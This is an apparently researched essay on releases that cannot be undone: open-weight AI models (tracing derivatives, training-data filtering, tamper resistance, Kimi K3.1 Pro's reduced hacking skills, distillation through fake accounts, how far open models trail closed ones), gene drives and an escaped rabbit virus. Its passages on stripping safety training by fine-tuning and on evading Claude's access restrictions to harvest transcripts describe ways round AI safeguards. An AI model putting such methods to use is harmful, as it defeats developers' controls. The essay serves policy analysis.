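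A developer can still reduce use of the old version somewhat by making the new one attractive. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends replacing a withdrawn model with a safer one, so that the old one becomes obsolete sooner. If a few popular derivatives account for most of the use, the developer can also write to their makers.

### Tracing the descendants

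A developer has to find the makers of derivatives before it can warn them, and the public descriptions of those models are often little help. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examines 500 model cards, the descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face, and identifies gaps in their information about a model's ancestry, safety training and observed behaviour.

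Researchers have developed other ways to establish a model's ancestry. A fingerprint test compares a model with possible parents, since an altered model usually keeps much of its parent's structure. Developers can also hide a pattern, called a watermark, in the weights before release and look for it later. A lineage map is a searchable collection of the known links between public models.

Tse and colleagues judge that people can get around fingerprints and watermarks with some effort, and the UK AI Security Institute agrees. The institute still considers such tools useful, as fingerprints are in criminal investigations. It thinks the main obstacle is getting them built into the sites that distribute models.

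Xu and colleagues checked the accuracy of the lineage links they had extracted by comparing their results for 417 repositories with the judgement of an AI model, GPT-5. By that measure, about 94% of the links they found were right, and they found about 94% of the links that existed. But they also wrongly assigned a parent to about three in ten of the repositories that had none.

Those figures cover only models whose uploaders left some public sign of their origin. Someone who renames a model and deletes its description can keep it off the map, although a fingerprint test might still identify it. None of these tools can find a copy on a private disk. A developer that traces a derivative still needs its maker to repair it or the platform to take it down.

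### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a developer can't repair the copies, it can try to build the remedy into the weights before release, so that every copy starts with it. Someone who holds the weights can remove safety training quickly and cheaply, so a more promising approach is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch on filtered data and compared them with one trained on unfiltered data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

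Their filter first searches each document for terms that are common in a collection of papers on risky areas of biology. Documents with at least two of these terms go to a classifier meant to separate worrying texts from ordinary biology. The strictest version skips the classifier and drops every document that the word search flags. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main training data and 9.36% from a smaller set used at the end of training. A milder version used the classifier on the final set and removed 4.96% of it. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

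O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the original questions, while guessing randomly among the four options would score 25%. So they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtering did not appear to reduce ability in unrelated subjects.

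They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, with up to 10,000 rounds of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. By their measure, filtering withstood more than ten times as much further training as the safeguards that developers add after initial training.

Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid one of the later safeguards. The first result is encouraging for modified copies, because most people who adapt a model presumably aren't trying to make it dangerous. These copies can inherit a gap in the model's knowledge automatically, whereas they keep a licence notice only if each uploader repeats it.

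The protection has limits. The attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which is little computing for a government or a large criminal group. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied with a question. They did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them 1,000 questions, each with the summary of a paper that contained the answer. Adding another safeguard after training helped with that problem, but no defence they tried withstood further training and supplied documents together.

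O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can search for such documents could read them without the model, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring if the reader needs the model to explain them. The researchers also tried mixing false biology into the training data but found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

### A retest of the filtered models

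Tse and colleagues consider filtering unusually durable because "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". But a user can teach the model the missing capability, so the strength of the protection depends on how much work that takes.

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model containing little harmful information won't necessarily be slow to relearn it. Two models can give identical answers and contain equally little about a subject, yet learn it at very different speeds. The researchers also constructed an extreme example, an artificial model that contains no information about the right answers but learns them in a single update.

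Rosati and colleagues also retested the strictly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*, in short training runs of 293 updates. Under ordinary conditions, the unfiltered model reached 68.9% on the questions in its new training data, and the filtered one reached 58.5%. The filtered model reached 69.3% under other conditions that left its initial answers unchanged. They could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance of its own.

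That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the experiment supports. A model can do well on its training questions partly by memorising them. On questions it hadn't trained on, the filtered model scored 54% even under the conditions that favoured it, compared with 60% for the unfiltered model. With only three runs of each, that gap could be chance, or some of the protection could have survived.

The mathematical argument is harder to dismiss. A developer publishing weights permanently needs the model to be protected against attacks that nobody has tried yet, and evidence that the model lacks some knowledge can't show that it has this protection. Filtering is still worth doing because it takes few resources and survives ordinary fine-tuning, but it isn't enough on its own to call a release safe.

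### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, applied a related idea to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model about 400 times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. It put the model into its own apps in October 2026 and published the weights in November. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI made the model by giving its predecessor, Kimi K3, a large amount of further training.

As this training increased, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For the public release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

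Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model solved a task if it produced a working attack within three attempts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, while Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed 9.5 points, or about a sixth of the 57-point gain over Kimi K3.

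There are two likely reasons why the effect was so much smaller than in the biology experiment. First, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start, while Moonshot worked with a model that had already finished its basic training. Second, hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model can be a good general assistant without knowing most facts about dangerous viruses, but it can hardly be an excellent programmer without understanding how programs fail. The 81% is also only the public model's starting point, since anyone with enough computing power can train it on the kind of material that Moonshot left out.

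Maier reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid going beyond what any AI could already do in hacking, and that it considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot didn't claim to have made the model harmless. It argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. It also argued that hacking abilities should spread gradually, which is the reasoning behind staged release too.

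Moonshot has a reasonable case for releasing K3.1 Pro if the release is judged by marginal risk. DeepSeek's open-weight model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, so withholding K3.1 Pro would not have kept that level of skill from the public. But if developers may release any model that is slightly behind the leaders, public models can become more dangerous as fast as the leaders improve.

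According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. No open-weight model had reached this level before, though neither model completed the institute's hardest range. Anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro about five months after the US government restricted Mythos 5.

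## Distillation and rival models: capabilities that spread without the weights

Even if Moonshot could delete every copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, including the ones other people had modified, users could probably soon find another model that did the same things. Another developer might already have trained a model on Kimi's answers, or could build a similar one from published research. Training a model of a given ability also gets cheaper over time, so a developer that can't afford it now may be able to later.

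### How an ability outlasts a model

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student can learn the steps as well as the conclusions. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and the developer then trains the student to score higher. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Once a developer has saved the teacher's answers, it can train a student on them even if the company hosting the teacher switches it off.

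A developer can also reproduce a model's capabilities without using the original model at all. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the largest version for fear of misuse. That August two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version. They followed OpenAI's published description and used about $50,000 worth of donated cloud computing.

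Five years later the programmer Andrej Karpathy trained a model of similar size and ability in 24 hours for $672. Faster chips and better software had cut the cost by a factor of about 75. Newer models cost far more, but their cost can fall too. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million at early 2024 rental prices. If that cost halved every year, it would be about $750,000 after three years, which many more organisations could afford.

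### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of getting around this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other data attached to the requests. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic also said that other companies, which it didn't name, had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

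The alleged scale then grew. In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, covers seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them:

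| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | more than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | more than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | more than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | more than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | more than 400,000 |

Anthropic bans the accounts it finds, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after losing the first. Anthropic has also made Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. Measures like these can slow future copying, but they don't affect transcripts already collected. SenseTime, another of the seven companies, bought some of its transcripts from data vendors. A developer trying to recall its model's abilities would have to find those transcripts too,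 and anyone who has them can copy them as easily as weights.

### What the companies and their defenders replied

None of the three developers accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Alibaba had not answered Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who called distillation a common technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. Distillation is common, but Anthropic complained about fake accounts and copying without permission.

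In July the dispute reached the White House, whose chief science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said evidence was lacking, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

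Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, joked that the company deserved a Guinness world record if it had copied Fable and trained a new model in 15 days, since Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15 (Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Xia left out the three days in June when Fable was also public, but the argument still has some merit. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot must have started training it long before Fable existed, so Fable's answers could have influenced only the last stages of training.

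Anthropic's September account offers little support for the specific claim about Fable, because it describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed mainly at Opus, an older and less capable line of Claude models. The broader charge that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers is more detailed, but the details come from Anthropic's private records. Anthropic has the best view of the evidence, but it also has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips.

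### How much the copying contributed

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a rival model gained. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but it may have used others only to answer customers. Alibaba also used Claude for engineering work on its AI projects.

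To measure the contribution, someone would have to train the same model twice, with the Claude transcripts and without them, and compare the results. The accused companies are best placed to do this and have no reason to publish what they find. In February Anthropic wrote that the companies' progress depended "in significant part" on American models, but gave no measurement. In September it said that its own experiments had produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies had collected, again without figures. The transcripts therefore probably did contribute to the companies' progress, but nothing published so far shows whether they account for a tenth of it or half.

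A test of K3's hacking skills provides an indirect clue about distillation. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models averaged 76.2% and K3 32.2%. The US models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 in none. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 was so much weaker here than on general tests. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so transcripts collected from Claude would contain few examples of advanced hacking.

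Anthropic's account of Zhipu fits this explanation. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another US company's model. But K3 might have been weak at hacking because Moonshot had given it little security training. Further training by Moonshot made its successor, K3.1 Pro, far better at it. Anthropic also says a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities from transcripts that hardly mention them, but if that effect were strong, K3 should have done better.

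### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers can measure how long open-weight models take to match earlier closed ones without knowing how much of the progress came from copying. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months for hacking skills. For open models released from January to September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

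The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or taking a program apart to see how it works. Each model had five attempts at each task. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old.

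AISI trusts the network result less because it rests on fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no defenders responding to the attack, so a model that succeeds in one might fail against a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured general ability with an index that combines many tests. For each open model, Raschka compared the day its weights became public with the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

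| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

Epoch AI, a research organisation, used its own combined index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. It had earlier estimated three months, so the gap on general tests has not clearly narrowed, although it has on AISI's hacking tasks.

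### Why the measurements differ

Part of the difference comes from when the lag was measured. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, though its score had not changed. An open model falls a day further behind every day until somebody publishes a better one, so the lag is smallest at release.

The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 tests, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and its score then overstates how well it handles new problems. This may inflate closed models' scores too, but the comparison suggests that it inflates open models' scores more.

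Indexes also differ in how much weight they give to skills such as programming and mathematics. K3.1 Pro scored level with Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index. On another index from the same testing company, it scored two points higher than Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). A developer can also deliberately widen the gap in one skill, as Moonshot did when it cut hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training.

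Comparing models over several years is also difficult because once most models score close to 100% on a test, their scores no longer show which is better. SemiAnalysis, a research company, therefore compares models within separate eras.

A lag of a few months can also hide a large gap in ability. GLM-5.2 was four months behind closed models on AISI's short tasks, but two closed models released in April 2026 had made some of the largest jumps the institute had ever seen, which left open models far behind in skill. AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict how soon open models would make the same jump, though K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5 on some of the institute's newer networks.

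All these measurements start from the day a closed model became available. Developers may have had equally good models in private before then, in which case the lag behind the best model in existence is longer.

### Marginal risk

A release adds little risk if equivalent tools already exist, and Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a method for judging releases. An analyst identifies a specific threat and who might carry it out, then establishes how serious the threat already is without open models and how well existing defences work. The analyst then assesses what the open model adds, how easily defenders could respond, and which assumptions the answer depends on.

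They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. For instance, a study might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses but not check whether the same information is on Wikipedia. Without that comparison, the size of the added risk is unknown, though this doesn't mean the model is safe.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the added risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open image models had made such images far easier to produce and defences were weak.

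The low rating for hacking was reasonable for the models of 2024 but is now out of date. AISI and its US counterpart found that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had initial access. Kapoor and colleagues had said their rating would hold only if better models didn't upset the balance between attackers and defenders. They also said their method couldn't determine whether to release a model, because it doesn't account for the benefits or for unforeseen risks.

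### Small additions that accumulate

Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk add up. Suppose, for example, that a rule allows any release that adds no more than 5% to the risk from models already public. Because each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, fifteen releases in a row could follow the rule and together double the risk (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08).

A regulator could avoid this by comparing every release with the models that were public on a fixed date. But if other developers keep publishing models, that baseline soon becomes outdated, and the regulator would blame a new release for abilities already available in models that anyone could download.

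On December 3, Amazon's Ergo was the best US open-weight model and trailed the closed models by 177 days, compared with 93 for K3.1 Pro. If no Chinese model had been public, and Ergo had turned out the same without them, the best public model would have been another 84 days behind on that index. A twelve-week delay helps people who need time to repair their systems, but it does not permanently reduce the risk. Any one developer can truthfully say that withholding its model would change little. But developers' decisions together determine how quickly dangerous abilities become public, so the marginal-risk argument works better as a defence of one release than as a policy for all of them.

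The fairer comparison for an open model is with other open models and with whatever attackers can get hosted ones to do. AISI and its US counterpart switched off the safeguards on the US models in their joint test to see the most those models could do. A criminal can't switch off a hosted model's safeguards. Even Zhipu, with skilled staff and hundreds of fake accounts, gave up on extracting hacking skills from Fable. An open model therefore adds substantially to what most attackers can do, even when a closed model has had the same skill for months.

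### Whether old weights become less dangerous

The original LLaMA is of little use to a criminal in 2026, largely because much more capable models are free to download. Their availability reduces LLaMA's share of the risk but not the total risk.

Better defences can reduce the total. If an old model can find a certain kind of software flaw, a company can use the same model, or a newer one, to find and fix that flaw first. But the fix protects only the machines that receive it, and some devices never get updates. Attackers can also learn from a published fix where the flaw was. In October 2026, researchers showed that GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

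Old weights can also become more useful, because people write better programs for running them and fine-tune them for new purposes. Open models tend to be cheap, too. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Someone running a mass fraud may care more about that difference than about having the most capable model.

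Later progress helps least when an old model is already good enough for misuse and its target can't be changed to resist it. Kapoor and colleagues expected people to keep misusing image models that were already public, even if every later model had robust safeguards. Many of those models run on an ordinary laptop or phone. Websites can remove the resulting images and the model versions tailored to make them, but not the copies on private devices, and the people pictured can't stop their faces from being used.

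Biological weapons could present the same difficulty. Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies in which language models gave little more access to the relevant information than the internet did, so the models of that time probably added little. But if a public model could one day guide an unskilled person through the whole process, the release of a better model a year later would not make the first one any less capable. Defenders would need vaccines, treatments and checks on laboratory supplies, which could take years to put in place.

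## Gene drives, a rabbit virus and persistent pollutants: other releases that cannot be undone

Biologists and chemists faced releases that nobody could undo long before AI developers did. In 1995 a rabbit virus escaped from a trial on an Australian island, and it still circulates on the mainland. Most factories stopped making PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, decades ago, but they persist in river mud and in whales. Geneticists have built a gene drive, a genetic element that a handful of animals might spread through a whole wild species, and so far they have kept it indoors. Each is hard to reverse for a different reason, and only some of those reasons apply to model weights.

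### How a gene drive spreads

Most animals have two copies of each chromosome and pass one of them, chosen at random, to each offspring. A gene on only one copy therefore reaches about half of the offspring. A gene drive is a genetic element that reaches more than half. Some gene drives occur naturally, and since 2015 researchers have also built artificial ones with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place.

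*Risks associated with CRISPR homing gene drive* (Courtier-Orgogozo, 2025) explains how homing gene drives work. The drive sits on one chromosome of a pair and contains a gene for a cutting protein and a guide that leads the protein to the matching place on the other chromosome. It may also carry a useful gene, such as one that stops a mosquito from transmitting malaria. In the cells that make eggs and sperm, the protein cuts the other chromosome. The cell usually repairs the cut by copying from the intact chromosome, and it copies the drive too. The animal then passes the drive to nearly all its offspring, and the process repeats in them.

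A short formula shows how fast this works. Let q be the share of chromosomes in the population that carry the drive, and let c be the conversion efficiency, the share of cuts that end with a new copy of the drive. If the animals mate at random, a fraction q² have the drive on both chromosomes and 2q(1 − q) have it on one. Animals with one copy would normally pass it to half of their offspring, but conversion raises that share to (1 + c)/2. In the next generation, the drive's share is therefore:

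q' = q² + 2q(1 − q) × (1 + c)/2 = q + c·q(1 − q)

This assumes that the drive does its carriers no harm. If c is zero, the share stays the same, as it does for an ordinary gene. If c is 0.9 and the drive starts on 1% of chromosomes, it passes 99% in ten generations:

| Generation | Share of chromosomes with the drive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 6 | 37% |
| 8 | 80% |
| 10 | 99.2% |

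At first, the share of the population carrying a gene drive nearly doubles each generation. Courtier-Orgogozo cites modelling in which a drive takes 10 to 15 generations to spread through a whole population, which is a couple of years for many insects.

### How few animals it takes

The cell sometimes repairs the cut without copying the drive. This usually leaves a small mutation at the target, so the guide no longer matches it. The chromosome is then resistant to the drive, and the animal's descendants can inherit it. Some wild animals are resistant by chance before any drive arrives. By 2018 several researchers had suggested that resistance would stop drives from invading wild populations, and some had implied that it could serve as a safeguard for experiments.

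In *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) tested that idea with mathematical models. They started from a simple rule for drives that harm their carriers. While such a drive is rare, it spreads if f(1 + P) is greater than 1, where P is the conversion efficiency and f is the carriers' reproductive success compared with wild animals. A drive with an efficiency of 90% can therefore spread even if its carriers have only slightly more than half as many offspring as wild animals (1/1.9 ≈ 0.53). Most drives that laboratories had reported by then had efficiencies between 37% and 99%.

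The rule describes averages, and a few released animals might die before they mate. So Noble and colleagues simulated a population of 500 in a model that included chance. They released 15 animals carrying a drive that reduced reproduction by 10%, and tested drive efficiencies of 15%, 50% and 90%. In all three cases the drive, on average, permanently altered most of the population, either by spreading or by leaving resistant mutations behind. At 50% efficiency, releasing ten animals was enough to make an invasion nearly certain.

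Resistance kept the drive from taking over completely, because resistant animals don't suffer the drive's harmful effects and eventually outbreed its carriers. At 50% efficiency, the drive's share peaked at about 35% on average. Keeping that peak below 10% would have required more than half of the wild population to be resistant beforehand, but a survey of flour beetles had found resistance at an average frequency of about 10%. When the drive fades, the mutations it caused remain, so the population doesn't return to its original state.

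Separating the populations gave little protection either. In a version of the model with five populations of 100 animals each, one migrant every two generations was enough to make it almost certain that a moderately efficient drive would escape from the first population.

Noble and colleagues' figure of ten animals does not apply to every release. In the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*, a mating produces about ten offspring that survive to adulthood, so chance has a larger effect, and their formula gives an equivalent release of about 33 mosquitoes. Their model also leaves out local ecology and the difficulty some laboratory strains have mating with wild animals. It covers drives that alter a population, whereas a drive that makes animals infertile might wipe out the local population before spreading to others.

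The basic prediction is still believable because something similar has happened naturally. A piece of DNA called the P element, which also copies itself within the genome, spread through wild populations of one fruit fly species worldwide in the mid-twentieth century. Courtier-Orgogozo reports that it is now spreading through a second species, probably after a rare cross between the two.

Noble and colleagues expected most laboratory drives to do little ecological damage if they escaped. They worried more about public reaction, because an unauthorised release could turn people against malaria projects that might save millions of lives. They concluded that self-spreading drives suit projects like these, which aim to reach every wild population of the target species.

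### Drives that fade out and drives that overwrite others

Gene-drive animals go on breeding after people stop releasing them, so a gene drive cannot simply be stopped the way insecticide spraying can. Researchers have therefore proposed drives with built-in limits, and others that could undo a drive already in the wild.

A daisy-chain drive splits the machinery into a chain of pieces. Piece A helps piece B copy itself, and B helps piece C, which carries the useful gene. Nothing helps A, so natural selection gradually removes it, then B, then C. A killer-rescue system combines a gene that kills its carriers with another that protects them. The killer gene dies out, and the rescue gene then loses its advantage and fades too. Both designs require larger or repeated releases to have much effect. There is also a small danger that two pieces of a daisy chain will exchange DNA and produce one that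 can spread itself indefinitely.

Other drives spread only when their share of the population is above a threshold. A few stray carriers in a neighbouring region should then die out, and managers could in principle end the drive by releasing enough wild animals to push its share below the threshold. But drives that are easy to control also have more trouble spreading. Backus and Delborne (2019) warn in *Threshold Dependent Gene Drives in the Wild* that this trade-off is not smooth, so a small error about field conditions could lead to a completely different outcome. In their example, a drive that looks safe could become highly risky if managers ignore the uncertainty about the trade-off.

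A reversal drive is meant to spread through a population and stop an earlier gene drive. Courtier-Orgogozo describes one kind that inserts itself into the first drive's cutting gene and disables it, and another that cuts out the first drive and takes its place. Neither has a cutting gene of its own, so each works only in animals that also carry the first drive. Whether a reversal drive succeeds depends on when people release it, how the animals are spread out, and how well each type reproduces, and in some models the first drive cannot be stopped.

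Even a successful reversal drive wouldn't restore the original population, because the animals would still carry artificial DNA. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* makes this objection and points out that a mass release of rescue animals is another permanent change to the species.

Courtier-Orgogozo considers a different method more promising. Researchers add a gene for a protein that blocks the cutting, and the animals inherit it in the ordinary way. In a large-cage experiment, males with this gene stopped a drive that would otherwise have wiped out the mosquitoes. But the researchers had to add new males every three or four days for weeks, and the drive was still present after more than 200 days. Outdoors, people harmed by one release would have to keep accepting more releases from the researchers.

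A reversal drive, if it worked, would at least spread by itself, which a corrected AI model can't do.

### Field plans in 2026

Nobody had released a gene drive into the wild when Courtier-Orgogozo's review appeared in 2025, and the best-known African projects are still some years from trying. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, and 95% of the burden fell on Africa. In *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* (Think Global Health, August 2026), Fredros Okumu argues that African countries should test gene drives themselves rather than dismiss them because of rumours. Mosquitoes are becoming resistant to insecticides, and malaria programmes had only $3.9 billion of the $9.3 billion they needed in 2024.

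In Tanzania, researchers at the Ifakara Health Institute and the National Institute for Medical Research are working on mosquitoes that can't transmit the malaria parasite. The work is still in the laboratory, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026). Dickson Lwetoijera of the Ifakara institute said a release could be considered in five to seven years, and named Ukerewe Island, in Lake Victoria, as a suitable place for pilot trials.

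Noble and colleagues warned that even a field trial on an apparently isolated island could send a gene drive across international borders. Kenya and Uganda share Lake Victoria with Tanzania, so a drive released on a Tanzanian island in the lake could reach them. They might well welcome fewer malaria mosquitoes, but they would need to agree before the trial, because they could hardly opt out afterwards.

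Burkina Faso has already stopped a much more cautious project, which released mosquitoes without a gene drive. Two national agencies and an ethics committee had approved the release, and local communities had agreed to it. On August 11, 2025, the research group Target Malaria released about 16,000 males whose offspring are almost all male (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*). The government suspended the project the same month. *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025) reports that officials sealed the laboratories and ordered all samples destroyed, and that insecticide was used against the released males.

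The government could change its mind because these mosquitoes had no gene drive. Even if some had survived the insecticide, their modification should have become rarer with each generation. If they had carried a gene drive, the same order would have closed the laboratories but would not have stopped the drive from spreading outside.

In 2018 members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that most countries but not the United States have ratified, agreed that a release should have the "free, prior and informed consent" of local and indigenous communities. Their October 2026 conference adopted further decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to the Convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

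Consent is harder to arrange when a gene drive targets a species that is a pest in one country and native to another. New Zealand announced in 2016 that it would eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050, and was reportedly considering gene drives. In response, Esvelt and Gemmell (2017) warned about accidental spread in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*. Possums are native to Australia and stoats to Europe, so a drive that worked perfectly in New Zealand could be a disaster if somebody carried animals with the drive back to their native range.

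### The virus that escaped from Wardang Island

Australia has already had an island trial go wrong. Thomas Austin brought European rabbits to the country in 1859 for hunting, and they spread across the continent. Farmers poisoned and shot them and destroyed their burrows. In the 1950s government scientists released myxomatosis, a viral disease that killed millions of rabbits until the survivors became resistant. By 1995 there were about 300 million rabbits, according to *rabbit calicivirus* (1999) by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

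CSIRO had another candidate, a calicivirus that kills rabbits and was already common in Europe. In March 1995 it began testing the virus in quarantine on Wardang Island, about four kilometres off South Australia. Staff checked the fences, trapped insects and sprayed insecticide. The virus was due for release in 1998 if the tests went well.

The escape followed an experiment that began on September 13. Meat & Livestock Australia's *Analysis of the Spread of Rabbit Calicivirus from Wardang Island* (1996) reconstructs what happened next. Warm weather from September 18 to 20 brought out more insects, and a light westerly wind was blowing. Blowflies that staff caught just outside the quarantine area on September 24 later tested positive for the virus. On September 29 staff found an infected rabbit outside the quarantine area, on the island's north-east coast. They poisoned and fumigated the island's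 rabbits, broke up the burrows, and recorded the last active case on October 19.

By then the virus was on the mainland. Infected rabbits turned up on the nearest part of the coast on October 12 and at Yunta, nearly 300 kilometres away, on October 28. The virus at Yunta matched the island's exactly, while the one on the nearby coast differed slightly. The simplest explanation is that insects carried the virus straight from the island to Yunta, probably before the emergency cull finished.

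The virus reached Queensland by December 1995 and crossed the state at a rate of at least 91 kilometres a month (Story, Berman and colleagues, 2004, *The impact of rabbit haemorrhagic disease on wild rabbit (Oryctolagus cuniculus) populations*). The Australian government began releasing it deliberately in October 1996, a year after the escape. Tasmania confirmed its first cases in January 1997, and infected insects had probably brought the virus there (Australian Bureau of Statistics, 2002).

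New Zealand was still hesitating over the virus in August 1997 when farmers in at least six South Island districts introduced it themselves, using the organs of infected rabbits from Australia, according to Animal People's *Germ war on rabbits* (1997). Insects may have spread the virus within Australia, but people who were tired of waiting for it brought it to New Zealand. People who repost a withdrawn AI model similarly spread something they want on their own initiative.

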